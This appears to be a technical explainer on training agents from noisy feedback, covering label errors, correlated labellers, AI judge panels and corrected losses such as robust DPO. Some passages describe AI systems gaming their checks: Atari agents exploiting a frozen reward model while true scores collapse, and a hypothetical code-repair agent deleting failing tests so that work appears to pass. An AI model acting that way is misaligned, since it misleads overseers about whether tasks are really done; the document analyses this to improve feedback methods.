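| Deep TAMER | A score to predict | When people judge relative to current behaviour | None; keeps all scores |
| Deep COACH | An estimate of an action's advantage | When the policy's usual choice improves | Reweights by the action's probability |
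| D-COACH | A target one step from the action taken | When the policy passes the target | Keeps a small buffer |
| BD-COACH | Training data for a model of the teacher | When the teacher's preferred behaviour changes | Predicts a correction for the current action |
| PEBBLE | Training data for a reward model | When the reward model changes, for stored rewards | Recomputes those rewards |

*PEBBLE* also tries to make early feedback more useful. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so comparisons of its behaviour give little information about the task. The method first lets the agent explore without human feedback, and collects comparisons only once the agent's behaviour is varied.

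### Deep COACH with flipped verdicts

Li and colleagues tested how well Deep COACH learns when some verdicts are wrong, both with an unlimited supply of new verdicts and with a fixed number. They ran three tasks, flipping verdicts independently at five rates from 0% to 40%, with ten random seeds per experiment.

| Task | Unlimited new verdicts | Limited budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole) | Learned slowly even with 40% flipped | Got much worse with noise and eventually unlearned |
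| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | Learned, but less well than from clean verdicts | Got much worse with noise and eventually unlearned |
| Door Key (unlocking a door) | Reached a score of up to 0.4 with 40% flipped | Levelled off at about 0.2 with 40% flipped |

The drop on Door Key looks smaller partly because even an untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance.

A limited budget leaves the agent short of information, as the exchange rate for noisy labels would suggest. The Cart Pole budget was 1,000 verdicts. For estimating an average, these are worth about 40 clean verdicts if 40% are flipped and about 640 if 10% are flipped. In a separate test, 1,000 clean verdicts were enough for a nearly perfect score but 750 were not. The exchange rate matches these results only roughly, because learning a policy is harder than estimating an average. Li and colleagues chose budgets large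 enough for the agent to succeed with clean verdicts but small enough that it might fail with noisy ones, so their results can't show how often a typical budget would be too small.

Too little information explains why an agent fails to learn, but not why it unlearns, because unlearning requires the agent to keep changing. The program may keep changing the agent by replaying stored labels after the feedback budget runs out. The published algorithm for CANDERE-COACH, the noise-filtering method that Li and colleagues propose, draws a batch at every step whether or not any budget remains, and so does the original Deep COACH. Li and colleagues do not say whether their Deep COACH runs did the same.

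If they did, the effect would have been large. The Cart Pole agent received one verdict every ten steps, so it would have used up its 1,000 verdicts after 10,000 steps. From then on, with batches of 256, it would have reused each stored verdict about once every four steps.

The update rule, as Li and colleagues write it, suggests how this could do harm. An approval has less effect as the action becomes more likely, but a rejection has more effect as the action becomes less likely. One mistaken rejection can therefore keep lowering a good action's score for as long as the program replays that rejection. Deep COACH's probability ratio would weaken this effect, but Li and colleagues omit the ratio from their formula, and it is unclear whether they also left it out of their code.

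Outdated verdicts can't explain the unlearning. The scripted teacher approves an action only if it matches the expert program's choice, whatever the agent usually does, so its verdicts never go out of date. The unlearning seems to require flipped verdicts, since the Cart Pole agent came close to the maximum score with the same number of unflipped ones.

Even so, the runs do not isolate the effect of replay, because an agent with an unlimited supply of verdicts draws each one less often and also has more of them, covering more situations. A direct test would give every agent the same 1,000 noisy verdicts and vary only the number of draws. Li and colleagues did not include this comparison or a run without replay.

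### Mistakes and missing cases in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues separated labelling mistakes from differences in human taste by replacing the annotator with a program that chose between clips by the true game score. They then made the program choose wrongly at different rates. Random mistakes at the rates seen in people did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so many pairs of clips contain none, and comparing them gives no information. With fewer informative labels, each mistake probably matters more.

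They also tested what happens when feedback stops. They froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent from scratch on its scores. No new agent did significantly better than one trained alongside a reward model that was still receiving new labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. These agents found behaviour that the frozen model overrated, and its predicted rewards rose while the true game score collapsed.

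The problem arose because the stored labels did not cover behaviour that the new agents discovered. When feedback continued, annotators could mark that behaviour down as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen feedback. But scores also dropped temporarily in some runs with continuing feedback, especially when the labels were noisy.

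Comparisons between clips should go out of date less easily than approvals, because the annotator compares one recorded clip with another, not with the agent's current policy. In practice, the Atari annotators still rewarded progress, tending to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to assign high reward to the movements themselves, and the agent got stuck repeating them, even if an annotator had only wanted to encourage a first step.

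### Preference labels across rounds of RLHF

Developers of language models often repeat RLHF in rounds, collecting new preferences on the latest model's responses each time, and must decide what to do with the old preferences. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared three options over four rounds. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model stood in for the human labellers.

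| Data for the new reward model | Comparisons used in round four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds together | About 4,000 | Best |
| An equal sample from each round | About 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| The latest round only | About 1,000 | Much better than a single round of RLHF |

Keeping all the comparisons worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data. The other two options used equal amounts of data, so comparing them is a better way to measure how useful old labels are. Replacing three-quarters of the latest comparisons with older ones did no harm and may have helped slightly.

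Several features of the experiment favour old labels. The simulated labeller never changed its standards, and each label compared two fixed responses, so no label could go out of date. In these runs, the language model also restarted from the same point each round, so it would have passed through behaviour similar to that in earlier rounds, which kept the old comparisons relevant.

The reward model also started from scratch each time and made five passes over its data. When the researchers kept all the data, four separate models each trained on the first round's labels five times, which carries less risk of memorisation than one model training on them twenty times. Wolf and colleagues do not report adding any labelling errors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when old mistakes accumulate.

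Carrying over the trained language model was riskier than carrying over the labels. When each round continued training the previous round's model, it often could not recover from over-optimising an earlier reward model. Its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

### Labelling a random sample of current cases

In the Arbital essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a more general argument for continuing feedback. Developers normally collect labels, train a system and then deploy it. The labels become less relevant as conditions change, and the system may have learned patterns that hold in the training data but not in use. He proposes continuing to label a random sample of the cases the system handles in use and to train on those labels.

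The system makes its decision before a random draw determines whether a person will judge it. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave differently on the cases that people will check. The labelled cases then differ from the rest only by chance, so a system that does well on them should also do well overall. A fixed store of labels can't give this guarantee, because its cases come from the past.

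The guarantee requires people to keep checking decisions for as long as the system is in use. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and people check 1% of them, the work takes eight minutes a day at the Atari annotators' rate of 750 labels an hour. If each decision takes ten minutes to judge, it takes nearly 17 hours. Christiano thinks the full procedure is overkill in most cases, and that developers can usually find something less demanding. He values it mainly as evidence that a robust solution is practical, should much more capable systems need one.

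Random sampling also finds rare failures slowly. If the agent makes one disastrous decision a day, a 1% sample will include one about every 100 days. Random selection doesn't make the labels accurate either, since our reviewer still misjudges one case in five.

A developer can combine this approach with replay by training on the stored labels and using the fresh sample to check whether they still apply. Suppose the agent's true error rate rises from 5% to 15% because its stored feedback is out of date. Its agreement with our reviewer's new verdicts would fall from 77% to 71%. Detecting that drop at two standard errors takes about 230 new verdicts, or a little over two days of checking at 100 a day. If the reviewer made no errors, agreement would fall from 95% to 85%, and about 50 verdicts would be enough.

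## When labelling errors are not independent

Two sets of labels with the same known error rate can teach a learner opposite things. Suppose a software agent repairs programs, and one in ten of its actions deletes a failing test and should be rejected. One team of labellers gets each verdict wrong with probability 10%, whatever the action. Another team judges every other action correctly but always approves the deletions, because its screen shows only that the remaining tests pass.

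| | Random errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a single verdict | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate of a majority of three | 2.8% | 10% |
| How often two labellers agree | 82% | 100% |
| Verdicts that conflict with the correct rule | 10% | 10% |
| Verdicts that conflict with a rule that approves deletions | 18% | 0% |

When errors are random, the correct rule conflicts with fewer verdicts than the rule that approves deletions, and more labels make the difference easier to detect. But the rule that approves deletions fits every label from the team with the blind spot, so a learner will adopt it and become more confident in it as labels are added. A trainer who knows only the average error rate can't tell which team supplied the labels. The ratio of 1/(1 − 2ε)² noisy labels per clean one holds only for the team with random errors.

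### What independence buys

The reviewer in the earlier examples errs one time in five. If three such reviewers judge the same action independently, the majority is wrong when all three err (0.2³ = 0.008) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096), which gives a total probability of 0.104. The same calculation gives 0.058 for five reviewers and 0.020 for nine.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that a reviewer still errs 20% of the time on cases a colleague has misjudged. The correlation ρ between their errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both reviewers always err on the same cases. At ρ = 0.2, the reviewer errs on 36% of the cases her colleague got wrong and on 16% of the others.

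If v is the variance of a single error (counted as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one), the share of wrong labels among n labels on the same case has variance

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Independent errors would give v/n, so n correlated labels have the averaging power of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten labels at ρ = 0.2 count as 3.6 and a hundred count as 4.8. However many labels the trainer buys, they never count as more than 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Rereading one stored label is the extreme case, because ρ is then 1 and any number of readings counts as one label.

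This effective number describes the variance of an average. It does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The next table shows why, using an error rate of 20% in every row. The last three rows also have the same correlation, so nine labels count as 3.5 in each.

| How the errors arise | ρ | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 9 wrong | Unlimited labels |
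|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Everyone misjudges 5% of cases and errs 16% of the time on the rest | 0.2 | 11.3% | 5.5% | 5% |
| Everyone guesses on 26% of cases and errs 9% of the time on the rest | 0.2 | 14.9% | 13.2% | 13% |
| Everyone errs 40% of the time on 44% of cases and 4% of the time on the rest | 0.2 | 15.9% | 11.8% | 0% |

In the last row, collecting enough labels will correct every case, because the right verdict is always the more common one. When labellers guess, extra labels on the guessed cases do not help. A trainer therefore needs to know how the errors cluster as well as how strongly they correlate.

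### Where shared errors come from

Difficult cases are the most obvious source of dependence between errors. If some cases confuse everyone, labellers make errors on the same cases even when they work alone and have nothing else in common. The last two rows of the table are examples.

Shared instructions can produce errors on easy cases too. If the guidelines tell labellers to reward thorough answers and never mention padding, careful people will approve padded answers for the same reason. Hiring more people to follow the same guidelines would not help, whereas rewriting the guidelines might.

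A labeller's habits make her errors correlated across cases. Suppose individual error rates average 20% but vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The errors in two labels from the same person then have a correlation of about 0.05. Even this small correlation has a large effect when each person supplies many labels. If 20 people supply 50 labels each, the 1,000 labels are only as useful for estimating the average error rate as about 290 independent ones. If one person supplies all 1,000, they are as useful as fewer than 20.

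Fatigue makes errors cluster in time. A labeller might err 10% of the time at the start of a session and 30% at the end. If she works through the cases type by type, the last type gets the worst labels, and the learner may treat her mistakes as a pattern. Shuffling the cases spreads the mistakes over all types, which makes them more like symmetric noise.

Several of these causes occur together in the control rooms of particle-physics experiments, where rotating non-expert staff, known as shifters, inspect charts and report whether the detector is working. In *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments*, Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues (2024) note that shifters apply different criteria and can't examine every chart thoroughly. They expect biases shared among shifters to cause the main difficulty in practice, because shifters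 on average know less than the few detector experts.

### Labels influenced by the learner

Jullian Parra and colleagues also studied labels that depend on the learner's own output. They trained a small program to classify artificial charts as normal or faulty, rewarding it with +1 when it matched a simulated shifter's verdict and −1 when it did not. They generated 2,000 charts in sequence and flipped the correct verdict with a probability of 30%, independently of the charts and the program. The program became more accurate than its labels, which were 70% accurate, as the theory of random errors predicts.

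They then let the simulated shifter see the program's verdict and its confidence p before answering. The shifter abandoned its own verdict for the program's with probability

0.95 / (1 + exp(−(p − 0.7)/0.02)).

This probability rises from 7% when the program is 65% confident to 94% when it is 80% confident. If the program is wrong about a chart and 80% confident, the shifter copies the mistake 94% of the time and makes it independently in 30% of the remaining cases, so the recorded label is wrong 96% of the time. Once the program's confidence passes about 68%, the labels repeat its mistakes more often than they correct them.

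Even so, the program again became more accurate than the 70% baseline. This was probably because its confidence was low early on, so the shifter mostly relied on their own judgement while the program learned the pattern. By the time the shifter began to copy the program, it was mostly right. It probably also helped that the charts were simple and the shifter's own errors were random. If a program became confident before it was accurate, or if its shifters shared a bias, its mistakes could become permanent. As Jullian Parra and colleagues note, a shifter who always followed the program would end its training.

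Copying also makes it hard to check the learner against its labels. A program that classifies 80% of charts correctly would agree with an independent shifter of this kind 62% of the time. If the program were always 80% confident and the shifter could see its answers, they would agree 98% of the time. To avoid this, developers can record the human verdict before showing the program's.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour being judged

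People probably make more mistakes when two options look alike, or when an important detail is hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests how such errors affect agents that learn from comparisons between clips of behaviour. The agents learn through a reward model, as in the Atari experiments. A script picked the clip with the higher true score, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of the choices.

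The main tests used three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged robot. The agents learned with RIME, a method that looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. The table gives average final scores over five runs with 30% of the labels flipped, and higher scores are better.

| Noise | Comparisons the program tends to flip | HalfCheetah | Walker |
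|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A random selection | 473 | 363 |
| Distance | Clips with similar states and actions | 381 | 517 |
| VAE | Clips that look similar after a neural network compresses them | 369 | 663 |
| Magnitude | Clips with very different joint forces | 440 | 625 |
| Uncertainty | Clips to which the reward model gives similar scores | 182 | 498 |
| Adversarial | Clips where the wrong label best fits the reward model | 408 | 550 |
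| Distance hybrid | Clips that combine similarity with uncertainty | 295 | 369 |

Every kind of feature-dependent noise did more damage than random flips on HalfCheetah, but most kinds did less on Walker. Two further hybrids, which combined uncertainty with the VAE or magnitude measure, were worse than random flips on both bodies. Across the three bodies and eight kinds of noise, feature-dependent errors led to lower scores than random flips in 83% of comparisons at an error rate of 10%, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. On three robot-arm tasks, they were worse in more than half the comparisons at every rate.

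These percentages are uncertain. For each task and rate, all eight kinds of noise are compared with the same five uniform-noise runs, so if those runs went unusually well or badly, all eight comparisons shift together. Scores also varied a lot between runs. For the four-legged robot at 10% uniform noise, the average was 575 with a standard deviation of 270. The researchers also tuned the mixture in the magnitude hybrid separately for each task and rate, which may exaggerate its effect. The results support the claim that different kinds of noise can do very different amounts of damage at the same error rate, but they don't support a general ranking of the kinds of noise.

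Mislabelling two nearly identical clips usually does little harm, because their scores should be nearly identical anyway. This may be why the Walker agent scored 360 with 40% distance noise but only 120 with 40% uniform noise. However, these mistakes are also harder to detect. If the reward model gives the correct choice a probability of 95%, a wrong label has a loss of 3.0, compared with 0.05 for a right one. At 55%, the losses are 0.8 and 0.6, which makes it hard for RIME to separate wrong labels from right ones.

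Li, Kethireddy and Das compared RIME with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, which have no defence against wrong labels. RIME came first in 6% of the HalfCheetah tests, 37% of the Walker tests and 44% of the four-legged tests. A method chosen at random from the four would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than chance on Walker and the four-legged body but much worse on HalfCheetah. RUNE tended to be the most stable. SURF often did worst, perhaps because it uses its reward model to label extra comparisons and so multiplies any mistake the model has learned.

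The researchers also replaced the script with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that interpret images and text. The models compared pictures from two tasks, balancing a pole and pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm.

| Task and model size | Error rate | Score with the model's labels | Score with random flips at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
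| Pole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Ball, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Ball, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Ball, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The agent learned to balance the pole from the model's labels even though 45.8% of them were wrong, an error rate close to guessing. It failed completely with random flips at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of pictures in which the pole leaned at similar angles. If the model had guessed on about 92% of the pairs and judged the rest perfectly, a thousand labels would be as useful as about 84 clean ones, provided the learner could identify the clean ones. With random flips at the same rate, a thousand labels are only as useful as about seven clean ones.

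At 7%, however, the model's errors did more harm than random flips, and none of the agents learned the ball task. The larger models had only one run each, too few to compare them reliably. Li, Kethireddy and Das conclude that the models make feature-dependent errors much as people do. Their examples support the claim about the models, but the experiments included no human labellers.

### Correlated errors among AI judges

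Some developers collect preference labels from several language models and keep the examples on which most of them agree. Researchers can measure how much the models' errors overlap by comparing each model's answers with trusted ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Hossain and colleagues used comparisons between pairs of responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for e-commerce products.

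| Panel | Error correlation | Votes it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Same work: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 5.1% of items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when unanimous. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. A simulation with independent errors predicted that the majority vote would be right on about 94%.

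Item difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation between models' errors. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed on them, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. Shuffling keeps each model's error rate and the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the models' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. However, some items may be hard for language models but not for people, and this test leaves the resulting errors unexplained.

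People's errors were less correlated than the models' on the same material. Kohli's human panels had effective sizes of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on three datasets. A panel whose errors have correlation ρ can count as at most 1/ρ independent votes, so the correlations between people's errors were at most 0.17, 0.21 and 0.25, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the models. The human majority defined the correct answer, which may have biased the comparison in people's favour.

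More varied panels of judges help in some settings. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found no such advantage on one of their main datasets, where frontier models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as models from one company (0.40). Pairing a frontier model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07.

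A larger effective number of votes does not make a panel more accurate. On 400 comparisons, the ten open judges counted as 3.75 votes, but their majority was right only 60% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. The three frontier judges counted as 1.4 votes and were right 93% of the time. Adding small open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number to 3.8, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier judges.

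### A second label or a new case

If errors are independent and new cases cost nothing to produce, three labels on three cases are worth more than three on one case, but this can change when cases are expensive. Suppose our reviewer charges one unit per verdict and each case costs c units to produce, perhaps because the agent has to work on a bug for an hour. A case with one label is worth 0.36 of a clean label and costs 1 + c. A case with three labels is worth 0.63 and costs 3 + c. Three labels per case give more value per unit spent when c is above about 1.7.

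Correlated errors raise this threshold. If labellers err 40% of the time on close calls and 4% on the rest, as in the earlier table, c has to be almost six, assuming close calls deserve approval as often as other cases. Second labels are never worth collecting if labellers share a fixed blind spot.

Because online services had made cheap, imperfect labels easy to buy, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied when repeated labelling improves training data. Their paper, *Get Another Label?*, concludes that choosing which cases to label again is worthwhile when labels are imperfect, and that the benefit is substantial for some combinations of label quality and cost. This applies to other labellers only if a second label has a reasonable chance of correcting mistakes in the first, which neither label quality nor cost measures.

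*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) presents a method for deciding whether to get a second label for an old case or label a new one. The method uses a classifier's prediction and any existing labels to estimate how likely each case's current or predicted label is to be right, giving more weight to annotators who agree with others. It then requests labels for the least certain cases, old or new.

Goh and Mueller compared this method with one that labels only new cases. The task was to choose a robot's direction from its sensor readings, and both methods started with 500 labelled examples and 1,500 unlabelled ones. Allowing second labels gave equal or better accuracy at every error rate. The advantage grew as labels became noisier, and Goh and Mueller call second labels vital above 20% noise. But the two methods also ranked cases differently, so some of the gain may come from better selection.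 The simulated annotators made random errors, which is the most favourable condition for second labels.

ActiveLab also beat other selection methods on photographs with real human labels, so it can work when errors are not simulated, but that test did not isolate the value of second labels. Errors that annotators share would probably go uncorrected, because ActiveLab always selects new cases over old ones on which the annotators and the classifier confidently agree. If annotators approved deleted tests often enough, the classifier would approve them too, and ActiveLab would no longer prioritise relabelling those cases.

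Al Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, spent 20% of the labelling budget asking the same annotator to relabel cases. With 30% of labels flipped at random, their method reached 95% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, compared with 91% for ActiveLab and 88% for relabelling cases at random. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, their method reached 47% and random relabelling reached 43%.

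In their theoretical argument, Al Forhad and Shi assume that errors are rare and independent, and treat the chance that a label is still wrong after k relabellings as e^(−ε)ε^k/k!. At an error rate of 30%, this gives 0.3% after three relabellings. That is far too optimistic, because even the majority of three independent labels would be wrong 21.6% of the time. They also argue that asking one annotator repeatedly is equivalent to asking several, since the average error rate can be the same. The two teams that judged deleted tests show that this argument is flawed, because a person who misjudged a case out of habit is likely to do so again, whatever her average error rate.

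Al Forhad and Shi also tested less uniform, class-conditional errors, in which each digit was mistaken for a particular similar one, such as 7 for 1. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 70% without relabelling, 84% with ActiveLab and 85% with their method, though ActiveLab had been ahead at rounds 25 and 35. They do not report making the simulated annotator repeat its earlier mistake when it saw the same image again, as a real person with a habit would.

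### What agreement can't show, and which tests can

If two labellers both have error rate ε, and every case has two possible verdicts, they disagree with probability

2ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ).

Agreement of 82% is therefore consistent with independent errors at a rate of 10%, a 20% error rate with an error correlation of ρ = 0.44, or a 30% error rate with ρ = 0.57. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the estimate of the agreement rate more precise but doesn't show which of these is true. The earlier inference that 25% disagreement implies an error rate of about 15% also assumes independent errors. If ρ is 0.2, the error rate is 19%.

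An expert audit by case type can reveal the blind spot in the opening example. Suppose an expert checks 20 verdicts on each of ten types of action, one of which is deleting tests. If errors are random, she should find about two mistakes per type. If the labeller has the blind spot, she will find 20 mistakes among the deletions and none elsewhere. The total is about 20 mistakes in 200 verdicts in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Rare types need their own samples, since 200 randomly chosen verdicts will include only about two from a type that makes up 1% of cases. The audit also works only if someone thinks to separate the relevant types.

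To estimate ρ, a trainer can have several labellers judge the same set of trusted cases and correlate their errors. The trusted answers need not be perfect. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the trusted answers, their estimate of the correlation moved only from 0.208 to 0.226. But if the expert who provided the trusted answers makes the same mistakes as the labellers, those mistakes will not be counted as errors.

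Repeated labels from different groups can reveal dependence without an expert. Suppose two teams judge the same actions, one using a screen that hides deleted files and the other using a screen that lists them. The second team makes no mistakes. Labellers agree every time within each team but only 90% of the time across teams, and every disagreement concerns a deletion. This pattern shows a systematic difference between the teams, but not which team is right, or even that either is wrong, because a difference in taste would produce the same pattern. The comparison also works only if the groups differ in whatever causes the error, since two teams using the screen that hides deletions would agree on every action.

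## Correcting the training loss with a known error rate

A trainer who knows how often labels are wrong can correct for the errors without knowing which labels are wrong. The correction changes the loss so that, averaged over the errors a labeller might have made, it equals the loss on the clean label. But a stored dataset contains only one set of errors, and a learner that replays it can still fit them. Most such corrections also assume that errors are independent and that their rate is constant or depends only on the true label, so they can't fix a systematic error such as labellers overlooking deleted tests.

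### Deriving the unbiased loss

Suppose a model gives an action a 90% chance of deserving approval. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the label is an approval and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it is a rejection. Let L(y) be the loss on label y and L(−y) the loss on the opposite label. Under symmetric noise, we need a corrected loss C that averages out to the clean loss whichever label is the clean one:

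(1 − ε)C(y) + εC(−y) = L(y)

εC(y) + (1 − ε)C(−y) = L(−y)

Solving these equations gives

C(y) = ((1 − ε)L(y) − εL(−y)) / (1 − 2ε).

Our reviewer errs one time in five, so the corrected loss weights the loss on the recorded label by 1.33 and the loss on the opposite label by −0.33. If the action above deserves approval, she approves it 80% of the time, which gives a corrected loss of −0.627, and rejects it 20% of the time, which gives a corrected loss of 3.035. The average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the same as the loss on the clean label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.545.

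Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived this loss in 2013 for the more general case of class-conditional noise. If ρ₊ is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good action and ρ₋ the chance that she approves a bad one, the corrected losses are

recorded approval: ((1 − ρ₋)L(approve) − ρ₊L(reject)) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

recorded rejection: ((1 − ρ₊)L(reject) − ρ₋L(approve)) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

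One of the earlier reviewers approves 30% of bad actions and rejects 10% of good ones. Her approvals get weights of 1.17 and −0.17, and her rejections get 1.5 and −0.5. Her rejections count for more because they are more reliable. If good and bad actions are equally common, 88% of her rejections are right, compared with 75% of her approvals.

Skipping the correction for this reviewer leads to wrong decisions as well as wrong probabilities. She is more likely to approve than reject any action with more than a one-in-three chance of being good, so a learner that fits her verdicts will approve such actions too. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the two kinds of label differently also corrects the decisions. For this reviewer, each rejection should count 1.5 times as much as an approval. Under symmetric noise the two weights are equal, so a flexible learner with enough data makes the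 right decisions without any correction, although its probabilities will be too close to one half.

### Forward correction and label smoothing

A trainer can add the known noise to the model's predictions instead of correcting the labels. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this forward correction. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p of being correct, a labeller with error rate ε would record that label with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose our reviewer, whose error rate is 20%, approves an action that the model gives a 90% chance of deserving approval. The probability of that approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and the loss is 0.30.

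The method extends to any number of classes by using a table that gives the probability of each recorded class for each true class. Forward correction multiplies the predictions by this table, while the unbiased loss multiplies the losses by the table's inverse. Patrini and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and losses such as cross-entropy, forward correction has the same best model as training on clean labels. This guarantee is weaker than unbiasedness because the forward-corrected loss need not match the clean loss for other models. Forward correction nevertheless did better than the unbiased loss in their experiments on images and film reviews.

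Label smoothing looks similar to the unbiased loss but adds the loss on the opposite label where the unbiased loss subtracts it:

(1 − ε)L(y) + εL(−y).

In effect, this adds the noise a second time. The next table shows the probability that a flexible model with unlimited data learns to assign to the correct or more popular answer. It assumes that the true error rate is 20% and that the trainer knows it.

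| Loss | Clean label is certain | Clean preference is 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 64% |
| Unbiased | 100% | 73% |
| Forward correction | 100% | 73% |
| Label smoothing | 68% | 58% |

Label smoothing keeps the answers in the right order but lowers the model's confidence further than the noisy labels already do. That can be useful when data is scarce. In the earlier example of a response that people compared only once, the ordinary loss pushed the estimated reward gap to infinity. Smoothing at 20% would stop it at ln 4, or about 1.4.

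### Three losses for preference labels

DPO calculates the probability of a recorded preference from the policy itself. If the label says that people prefer response a to response b, then

p = σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b))),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, β is a constant and σ converts log-odds to a probability. All three corrections carry over by using this p. The unbiased loss becomes robust DPO, the method that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed. Label smoothing becomes conservative DPO. Forward correction becomes the likelihood of the noisy label.

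Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object to the noisy-label likelihood and conservative DPO because neither loss equals the clean loss on average. This matters more for conservative DPO because its best policy also differs from that of clean training. Patrini and colleagues' theorem implies that the noisy-label likelihood has the same best policy as clean training.

Each loss moves the policy toward the recorded preference by an amount proportional to a weight. The table gives these weights for an error rate of 20%.

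| Loss | Formula for the weight | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − p − ε | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Conservative DPO pushes p back down once it passes 80%. The noisy-label likelihood nearly ignores labels to which the policy gives a very low probability, because these are probably mistakes. Robust DPO increases the weight of every label, right or wrong, by 0.33. This works on average because right labels outnumber wrong ones. With 20% of labels wrong and a policy that gives the clean preference a probability of 95%, the average push toward that preference is 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.05, the same as with clean labels.

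Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared robust DPO with the alternatives in the film-review experiment with 40% of preferences flipped. They also applied the same corrections to a reward model, then used that model to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

| Training loss | Average reward with DPO | Average reward with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, noisy labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
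| Conservative | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Robust DPO was also tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, whose true error rate is unknown. Among assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.1 gave the best results. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved on the starting model's win rate against human-preferred responses by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. GPT-4 judged the responses.

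The film-review runs barely reused their labels. Each DPO run drew 16,000 pairs from a store of 10,000, or 1.6 passes.

### Replaying one set of errors

The unbiased loss is correct on average over the reviewer's possible mistakes, but replay repeats the particular mistakes she made. When a model can fit a label separately from the others, the correction makes memorisation worse. Suppose she wrongly rejected a good action, and the model has a weight that sets the log-odds of the verdict on that action and affects nothing else. The weight starts at zero, and the program replays the wrong label 1,000 times with a learning rate of 0.1. The model then gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the mistaken verdict under the ordinary loss, and about 10¹⁵ to 1 under the unbiased loss, where the odds continue to grow exponentially with further replay.

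The difference comes from the negative term in the unbiased loss, which subtracts the loss on the opposite label. The subtracted loss grows without limit as the model's probability of the opposite label approaches zero. The table shows the loss on one stored label when ε = 0.2.

| Model's probability of the recorded label | Ordinary loss | Unbiased loss | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
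| 90% | 0.11 | −0.63 | 0.30 |
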